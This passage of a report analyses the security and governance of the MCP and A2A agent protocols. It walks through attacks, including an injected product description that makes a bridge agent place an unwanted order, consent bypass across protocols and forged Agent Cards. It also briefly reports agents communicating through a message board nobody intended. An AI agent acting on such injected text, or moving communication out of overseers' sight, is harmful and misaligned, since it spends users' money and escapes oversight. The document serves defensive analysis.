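The researchers also built formal models for the three weaknesses above, which a computer can search exhaustively within set limits. Each model included A2A's existing protections and still allowed the attack. Adding the proposed remedy prevented the attack. This is good evidence that the remedies address the stated problems. It doesn't show that they work with existing software, and the researchers haven't yet tested compatibility with the official A2A libraries.

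They reported context injection and identity loss to the A2A project before publication. According to the paper, the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded, and the two groups are working on the issues. The paper doesn't describe the reply or give a date for a fix.

### Why two protocols can each pass and fail together

Zheng and Zhang's *AgentRFC*, from March 2026, defines 11 principles for agent protocols, including verifiable identity, user consent, the rule against growing permissions, and revoking credentials at the end of a session. The researchers built small formal models of five protocols, including MCP and A2A, and used a program to search for sequences of events that broke each principle. The program found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle.

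Many of these violations are omissions. A2A failed the rule against growing permissions because its specification doesn't address them, not because it broke one of its own rules. The researchers label such cases separately from violations of mandatory rules, so the labels are more informative than the total of 33.

The more surprising result came from combining protocols. The researchers modelled five combinations and checked 21 security properties across them. Twenty failed.

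Suppose a company runs a bridge that reads product information through MCP and sends orders to suppliers' agents through A2A. An attacker edits a product description on a catalogue site to include "order 400 units". The bridge receives this text from the real catalogue server, with a valid MCP token, so the checks on the MCP side pass. The bridge then turns the text into an A2A task and sends it with the company's login. The checks on the A2A side also pass, because the company is allowed to place orders.

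In this situation, MCP is safe only if the host distrusts what tools return, and A2A is safe only if the client sends what its user wants. The bridge is both the MCP host and the A2A client, and neither standard requires it to check whether the writer of the text returned by a tool had permission to place an order. Testing MCP and A2A separately can't reveal that the bridge fails to meet these conditions, because each test is run on the assumption that the host or client meets them.

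Consent can be lost in the same way. The host may ask the manager before every call to the MCP tool `place_order`. But if the supplier's agent also accepts orders through A2A, the purchasing agent can place the same order there without anyone asking the manager. Chains of MCP servers did worst in the study, failing all five properties checked for them.

The 20 failures out of 21 do not prove that combined systems are almost always unsafe. No protocol states how a bridge should behave, so the models contain bridges without protections that a careful developer might add. The models are also tiny, with two or three agents and two permissions. A failure in one is a real failure of that model, but a property that holds might still fail in a larger model. The findings are also preliminary. Zheng and Zhang ran 42 tests on real software but withheld the details until the affected developers had time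 to respond.

### What later revisions fixed

Zheng and Zhang cite the November 2024 version of MCP, although they mention that OAuth arrived in March 2025. Some of their criticism therefore applies less well to the current text. Model Context Protocol (2025) required clients to name the server a token is for. Credentials were supposed to expire when a session ended, but the July 2026 revision removed sessions.

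A2A has changed less. Version 1.0.1 came out in May 2026, before the A2ABreak paper. AGNTCY's August review of the specification and its working draft still found no standard way to bind a credential to a task or to revoke it.

| Problem | Rule now | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses an MCP token at the wrong server | Servers MUST check the intended recipient | MCP's login framework is optional |
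| A client sends a login code to the wrong authorization server | Clients MUST check the issuer's name if it is present | Authorization servers SHOULD send the name but don't have to |
| An MCP server forwards its caller's token | Servers MUST NOT do this | The rule depends on the server obeying it |
| MCP credentials outlive the work | Authorization servers SHOULD issue short-lived tokens | Nothing ties a token to a single run |
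| An A2A agent reuses an approval | Working draft: MUST NOT assume that it covers later messages | Others have to define its scope and lifetime |
| An outsider enters an A2A context | None | Each developer has to add an owner check |
| A request through A2A loses the original user | None | Companies have to add this themselves |
| A bridge connects two protocols | None | Each developer has to secure the bridge |

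MCP's fixes mostly address problems with a single connection between a client and a server, for which OAuth had standard answers. The remaining gaps arise when a task passes through several agents, often in different companies, and it is less clear who should fill them.

### Carrying the chain in a token

The parts of a solution already exist. Token exchange, an OAuth standard, lets a program trade one token for another suited to the next step. For the delivery, the supplier's agent could ask the buyer's authorization server for a token that lets the shipping agent book the dock and nothing else. The server can compare the request with what the supplier's agent is allowed to do and refuse any extra permission, which enforces the rule against growing permissions.

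AGNTCY has published an example of what such a token might contain. Adapted to the chargers, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.buyer.example",
  "sub": "employee-207",
  "exp": 1796835600,
  "cnf": {"jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy..."},
  "act": {
    "sub": "shipping-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "supplier-agent",
      "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent"}
    }
  },
  "a2a": {"taskId": "task-9c1"},
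  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["book_slot"],
    "locations": ["https://dock.buyer.example"]
  }]
}
```

The top-level `sub` is the manager, for whom all the agents are acting. The nested `act` fields list the agents in the chain, starting with the one that now holds the token. `authorization_details` contains the permission, `taskId` limits it to one task, and `exp` is the token's expiry time, 17:00 on 9 December. The authorization server signs the whole token, so the supplier's agent can't add itself to a different chain or change `book_slot`.

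The `cnf` field ties the token to a key that only the shipping agent has, and the shipping agent has to prove with each request that it holds the key. The supplier's agent therefore can't use the token even if it keeps a copy. This kind of token, called a sender-constrained token, stops intermediaries from using credentials they collect, but it doesn't stop the shipping agent from misusing its own token, for instance by booking the worst slot of the day.

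The same information could make the request the manager sees more specific, before any token exists. The purchasing agent could display a signed statement that the supplier's courier wants to book one dock slot for order Q-118, instead of a vague request for access.

This format is an illustration, and AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens today. Its software can already verify who published an agent and control which tools the agent may call. It still lacks the token format, a link between its own approval step and A2A's paused tasks, and a way for an A2A request to specify an operation so that access rules have something definite to check.

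AGNTCY proposes an optional A2A extension in which the client declares the operation in advance. The declaration must only narrow what the caller may do, because if it could add permissions, a purchasing agent could declare itself allowed to see every customer's prices.

Several IETF drafts deal with parts of the problem. One would add A2A information to Transaction Tokens, which carry a user's identity and the history of a request from one program to the next. These tokens work within a single trust domain, such as one company's systems. They could help Eon, whose own A2A agents didn't receive the user's identity, but wouldn't by themselves cover the whole chain from the buyer to the courier. Another draft describes how to apply existing standards to agents and identify the gaps, without defining a new protocol. Anyone can submit an Internet draft, and many never become standards.

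Proving an agent's skills requires a different kind of document. For example, a customs authority could sign a statement that the courier has a broker's licence, and the purchasing agent could check the signature before sending the invoices. AGNTCY's Agent Badge looks similar, but for A2A agents it only wraps the agent's own card in a signed credential, so it can still list skills the agent doesn't have.

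The A2A Project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets a remote agent request credentials from its client during a task. The supplier could use it to check whether the buyer has a licence for restricted goods. Lotfi and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which the client needs proof about the remote agent. Even a genuine licence wouldn't show that the courier's agent handles a particular shipment competently.

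### The cost of knowing everyone in the chain

A complete record of a chain exposes information that companies normally keep private. The token above shows the courier that employee 207 ordered something, and if the number never changes, the courier can link all of that employee's deliveries. The buyer learns which courier the supplier uses. In a longer chain, the buyer might discover that the supplier buys the chargers from a competitor and resells them. A2A's designers kept agents' work hidden partly to protect such secrets.

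The authorization server can reduce the exposure by replacing the employee's number with a new random reference for each order, which only the buyer can look up. The supplier could likewise identify the courier as "approved carrier 12". An investigator would then need records from several companies to reconstruct what happened.

*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes a shared ledger where anyone involved can check whether an agent's credentials are still valid. The design stores the credentials themselves outside the ledger, because they may contain personal data and nobody can delete ledger entries. A monitoring system can revoke a compromised agent's credentials everywhere at once, but every company has another system to run and depend on.

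Signatures take up space too. Three delegations signed with ECDSA, a common signature type, need 192 bytes of signatures (3×64). Budzyn and colleagues put the size of each ML-DSA signature, which is designed to resist quantum computers, at 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, so the same chain would need at least 7,260 bytes. That amount is trivial for an order of chargers, but not for a drone on a slow connection.

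The larger difficulty is getting the companies to agree. The dock's booking system has to recognise the courier's agent, the authorization server has to interpret requests from the supplier, and all of them have to replace keys and revoke credentials when something goes wrong. An error in any of these can stop the chargers from being delivered.

A company can often avoid the chain instead of securing it. The purchasing agent already has permission to book the dock, so it can reserve the slot itself and give the supplier a booking reference to pass to the courier. The reference should be valid only for that delivery, so a copy is useless afterwards. The manager then doesn't have to decide whether to trust a request from an agent two companies away.

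## Who sets the rules for agent communication

Lotfi and colleagues want A2A to carry a signed record of every agent in a chain. That decision belongs to a committee with eight seats, held by Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. In MCP, two Anthropic employees have the final say on any change. Both projects nevertheless belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software.

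### From two companies to one foundation

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after announcing it. The Linux Foundation (2025) promised that the protocol would remain vendor neutral. Anthropic's MCP followed on 9 December 2025, when the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation with MCP among its first projects. A2A moved into the new foundation on 17 August 2026. By then the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

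The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) doesn't write the protocols. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, its board chair, Nalley (2026), explains that a Governing Board sets the foundation's strategy and a Technical Committee reviews projects that want to join. Each of the eight members in the top tier, Platinum, has a seat on that committee. Credal's *What Is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)?* lists the Platinum members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

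The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) decide on changes to it. They hold their seats as individuals and keep them if they change employers. Core Maintainers vote on proposals, but the two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and can appoint or remove Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these rules, and each change needs the votes of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. The other maintainers, who include employees of Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, therefore can't remove the veto unless the Lead Maintainers propose it.

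A2A gives the seats on its committee to companies. Under a March 2026 copy of the Agent2Agent charter, from before the move, half the committee is a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so four representatives can hold a valid meeting and three of them can pass a motion. A vote held outside a meeting needs five. Under the same charter, the committee is to choose a permanent way of filling its seats, which would take effect 18 months after the project began, in late December 2026, unless the committee picks another date.

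The Agentic AI Foundation argues that an alliance of competitors holds together only "under governance that no single participant controls". A2A fits that description better than MCP does. Anthropic as a company has no formal vote on MCP's rules, but two of its employees can block any of them. The specification's open licence is the main check on this power, because unhappy companies could copy the specification and start a rival version, though they would then lose the main benefit of a common standard.

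### How a proposal becomes part of MCP

Suppose a security researcher wants MCP to require hosts to ask the user again whenever a server changes a tool's definition, which would help against rug pulls. The researcher writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal. According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, it then goes through these steps:

1. A working group, made up of volunteers who look after one area of the protocol, agrees to sponsor the proposal. If no group does so within 180 days, the maintainers close it, though a later sponsor can revive it.
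2. The researcher builds a prototype that reviewers can run. A design document alone isn't enough.
3. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it, or send it back with comments.
4. After acceptance, the researcher writes the specification text and completes a reference implementation. If the change affects behaviour that other programs can observe, someone also has to write a conformance test.
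5. The sponsor checks all this and marks the proposal as final.

Proposals outside the Model Context Protocol project's current priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, and the project closes its review window two and a half months earlier. A proposal started in December will therefore probably have to wait for the September release.

The conformance test is a recent requirement. Developers of the MCP libraries previously worked from English prose, and tests written later sometimes showed that two "compliant" libraries behaved differently. The sponsor must now ensure that a file lists every MUST and SHOULD in a proposal, each with a test or a reason for not testing it.

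The tests cover only what another program can detect, such as a message or an error code. A test server could change a tool's definition and record whether the host calls the tool again, but a second call wouldn't show whether a person had approved the new definition. Model Context Protocol lets sponsors leave rules about what a client displays out of the tests, and a proposal made up entirely of such rules needs no test. A library that ignores a SHOULD gets a warning, not a failure. The tests are therefore much better at keeping programs compatible than at showing that users are in control.

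Rules for removing features matter too, because a company may have built its approval process on a feature that is later removed. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol now keep a deprecated feature for at least twelve months after the release that deprecates it. Roots, Sampling and Logging were deprecated on 28 July 2026, so the planned release of September 2027 is the first that could drop them, though the maintainers can keep them longer. They can also shorten the wait to 90 days if a feature can't be fixed in place and either attackers are exploiting it or someone has published a security advisory about it.

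This policy came too late for anyone who relied on sessions. Zuplo points out that the July revision removed sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first.

### Who is missing

Most of the foundation's members sell agents, cloud services or software that agents use, but a few do not. IT Brief New Zealand lists Consumer Reports, the government of New South Wales, Sandia National Laboratories and the US Army among the associate members. They can join the working groups, which are open to every membership tier, but these groups only make proposals to the board and the Technical Committee.

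Nobody in this structure represents the office manager who has to read approval messages, the small supplier that has to implement whatever the large ones agree on, or the person who loses money because somebody else's agent made a mistake. They can take part in principle, since anyone can draft an MCP proposal and attend public discussions. But getting a rule adopted takes a prototype and months of work, which favors people whose employers pay them to do it over those who would have to do it unpaid.

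It is hard to show that this has changed the rules. MCP only recommends confirmation prompts for tool calls, as one would expect if companies that make hosts wrote the rule, but an engineer with no commercial interest might make the same choice. MCP also requires clients to let users decline elicitation requests. A consumer representative would be most useful on questions that fall between these two cases, such as whether a payment should ever go through without a prompt.

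### What a MUST can enforce

The words MUST, SHOULD and MAY have had fixed meanings in internet standards since 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD lets developers depart from a rule if they have a good reason and have considered the consequences. These words bind only developers who claim to follow the standard, and neither the MCP nor the A2A project inspects those developers' software for compliance.

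A MUST works best if the program on the other end can detect a violation and refuse to continue. MCP servers reject requests that lack a protocol version, so a developer who forgets it finds out within minutes. Other rules depend on somebody looking:

| MCP rule | Strength | Who could notice a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The client states the protocol version in every request | MUST | The server, at once |
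| The server accepts only tokens meant for it | MUST | A tester who sends it the wrong token |
| The server sanitises tool results | MUST | Someone who reads its code |
| The host lets a person refuse a tool call | SHOULD | The user |
| The client logs tool use | SHOULD | An auditor, usually after something has gone wrong |

Developers break rules that nobody checks. Zheng and Zhang reported in a March 2026 paper that MCP's reference library did not sanitise tool results at all, although the specification said servers MUST do so. That rule is hard to follow, but checking a token's intended recipient takes only a few lines of code. MCP has required this check since June 2025, yet many servers still skip it, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*.

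Consent, logging and sandboxing mostly happen inside the host or on the user's computer, where a server can't observe them. Changing SHOULD to MUST for these safeguards would still give customers a clear sentence to put in a contract and make it embarrassing for a company to leave them out. The Linux Foundation controls the use of the project's name, so it could go further and let only tested products advertise themselves as MCP-compatible. At present, the test results determine only the grades the project gives its libraries. A library needs to pass every test for the top grade and 80% of them for the next.

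### Making signed Agent Cards mandatory

Signed Agent Cards show what changes when a safeguard becomes mandatory. At present, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, operators may sign their cards, and clients should verify any signatures present. Frameworks follow this rule closely. In AG2, signing and checking are separate options that developers must each turn on, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

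The words "when present" create a weakness. In an attack that Ghumare reports under the name shadowing, an attacker copies the supplier's card but changes the address. If the attacker also deletes the signature, a client that accepts unsigned cards has no reason to be suspicious.

| Situation | Signing optional | Signing and checking mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker changes the address and deletes the signature | The client may accept the card | The client rejects it |
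| An impostor signs a false card with a new key | The client accepts it unless it has a list of trusted keys | The same |
| A small supplier has nobody to look after its keys | It can still take part | It has to pay someone or stay out |
| A supplier replaces its key without telling anyone | Clients that don't check are unaffected | Orders stop until clients get the new key |

The second row is the strongest argument against a simple mandate. A mandate is worth the trouble only if clients also know which key belongs to which supplier. This is easy for approved suppliers, because the two companies can exchange keys when they open an account. Someone would have to vouch for the key of a supplier that the agent has just found on the web.

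The web had a similar problem with encryption, and encrypted connections became normal even though the web's basic standard didn't require every site to use them. Free certificates made encryption cheap, and browsers began to label sites without it as "not secure". The equivalent for A2A would be for the large platforms to reject unsigned cards from outside a customer's own company but still accept them from internal agents. That would achieve most of what a MUST could, and the platforms could start before the committee reached any agreement.

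### Whether open standards help oversight

Anthropic argues that open protocols allow developers to design security in once, instead of patching it together for each deployment. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) makes a similar argument about MCP's July revision, describing several of the technical changes as governance tools, such as the headers that a gateway can use to authorise calls and the trace ID that connects the records in an audit trail. If every agent reaches its tools the same way, a company can check permissions and keep logs in one place.

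The July revision partly supports this. Once MCP required clients to check the name of the authorization server, one change to each library could protect every application that uses it. But both standards still lack most of what an overseer wants, including a log of who approved what. They make a single control point possible, but a company has to build it and keep agents from bypassing it.

The case for inspection by outsiders is stronger. Lotfi and colleagues found 11 weaknesses in A2A by reading its specification, and Stein could count payment tools across thousands of public MCP servers. Neither could have done this with private connections between companies. It is less clear how quickly such findings lead to fixes. The A2A project was still working on two of the weaknesses when Lotfi and colleagues published.

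Supporters also expect less dependence on one vendor, which Google gave as a reason for donating A2A. A company with an MCP server for its stock system can switch to another model without rewriting the server, and a customer who can leave has more influence over how a vendor handles safety. The customer still depends on the few people who decide what goes into the next version of the protocol.

A common standard also spreads mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that similar agents can fail in the same way at the same time, and that errors can pass from one agent to the next. OX Security, for example, traced flaws in ten products to the way Anthropic's MCP libraries start local servers. One repair to the libraries could protect all ten, but Anthropic considered the behaviour intended and left protection to each developer.

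Another worry is that standards make it easy to build networks of agents that nobody supervises. The Agentic AI Foundation advertises something close to this, saying that A2A agents can delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff". The number of MCP servers that can execute payments rose more than thirtyfold in 13 months, although better models would have increased demand for such tools anyway. Agents can also form networks without a standard. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that METR investigated used a message board that nobody had meant them to use. A standard format would at least have made their messages easier to recognise.

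Finally, A2A assumes that the buyer can't see how a remote agent does its work. This can cause problems even inside one company, as when Schifter complained that Eon's assistant gave an answer without enough information for a second person to check it. But a supplier wouldn't open its pricing system to customers under any protocol, and a private interface wouldn't let the buyer see any more than A2A does. A2A could offer a standard way to request evidence, such as the price list behind a quote. Without one, buyers will get used to accepting answers that they can't check.

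Of these arguments, outside inspection has the strongest evidence, and shared flaws are the best-documented drawback. Both arise because many products use the same public text and code. Openness therefore helps oversight most where someone has the job of looking for flaws and the power to get them fixed.

### What public bodies ask for

Governments have mostly asked for what MCP and A2A leave to individual products. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. That month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how companies could identify agents, limit their permissions, and link their actions to a responsible person. The paper listed MCP and OAuth among the standards it might build on. NIST's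 guidance and the NSA's advice on securing MCP are both voluntary.

Anthropic wants NIST to do more, and suggests it could maintain shared benchmarks for agents' resistance to prompt injection. It points out that companies test this with their own methods and that nobody verifies the results independently. Shared benchmarks would show customers how a whole product behaves under attack, which a conformance test can't do.

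The EU AI Act sets binding rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring people for credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically, and their operators must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They should also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily, so a prompt that people approve by habit would be a poor way to meet that requirement.

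These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that buys chargers would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but the same framework and MCP connections would be covered if the company used them to rank job applicants, because the rules depend on what a system is for.

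Singapore wrote its guidance specifically for agents. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, recommends that companies limit what an agent can access before deploying it, make specific people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. It also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and warns that reviewers can become complacent. The framework is voluntary, but companies that ignore it are still legally responsible for what their agents do. It is the most useful of these documents for the charger purchase because it covers low-risk business tasks that the EU's high-risk rules leave out.

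### Identifiers and registers for agents

Holding someone responsible for an agent requires knowing whose it is. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers, so that people who deal with an agent can find out what it is and who is behind it. An A2A card provides some of this information, but the agent's operator writes it and no official body checks it. Buyers also have no standard register where they could look up an unfamiliar agent.

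Agent Community wants to create a register of agents through the internet's naming system, and has applied to run a new domain ending, `.agent`. Its proposed commitments would be written into its contract with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, and ICANN could then enforce them. Neither MCP nor A2A has a comparable enforcement mechanism. The commitments would cover only agents whose operators chose a `.agent` address, so a fraudster could avoid them by using a different one. ICANN still has to approve the proposal.

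Whoever runs a register also has to decide how much it reveals. The Internet-Draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) proposes cards that let an agent disclose selected facts, each of which the other side can verify. For example, the supplier's agent could prove that a registered company operates it without showing its full list of skills. This would address some of the privacy problems of a public register, but someone trustworthy would still have to confirm the facts first.

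The EU is setting up a public database of high-risk AI systems, but each entry describes a product that may have thousands of copies running. An investigator tracing a suspicious payment needs to know which copy made it and for whom. For most companies, the practical solution is an internal register that lists each agent, its owner, its permissions and the person who can switch it off. The register would require no new standard and could start as a spreadsheet.

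### Who answers for harm across several companies

Suppose an attacker edits a product page so that a bridge between MCP and A2A orders 400 chargers instead of 40. The supplier ships them and sends a bill. The order was placed with the buyer's login, and in most US states a contract made by the two sides' software can be valid even if no person reviewed it. The buyer may avoid paying if the supplier should have realised that 400 was a mistake. Otherwise it will probably have to pay, then try to recover the money from the bridge's vendor, whose contract may well exclude such losses, or from an attacker it can't find.

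Companies can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer had relied on a chatbot's wrong answer about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The case involved one company and one customer, and it doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to see why a supplier's sales agent would be treated differently.

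Longer chains make the loss harder to trace. If the courier's agent books the wrong dock slot, the buyer usually has a contract only with the supplier, and the supplier has one with the courier. Each company claims from the one it contracted with, and each has only its own logs. Because A2A doesn't carry the original user's identity, the courier may not be able to show whose instructions it was following.

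The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They let people claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but they don't cover a company's purely financial loss from a bad order. Suing the people who wrote MCP is also unlikely to succeed, because its licence disclaims liability for most losses.

The parties therefore have to settle these matters by contract. The buyer and the supplier can agree that an order above $2,000 isn't binding until a named person confirms it, that orders with the same number count as one order, and that each side will keep its records of a task for a fixed period and hand them over in a dispute. The supplier can put the same terms in its contract with the courier.
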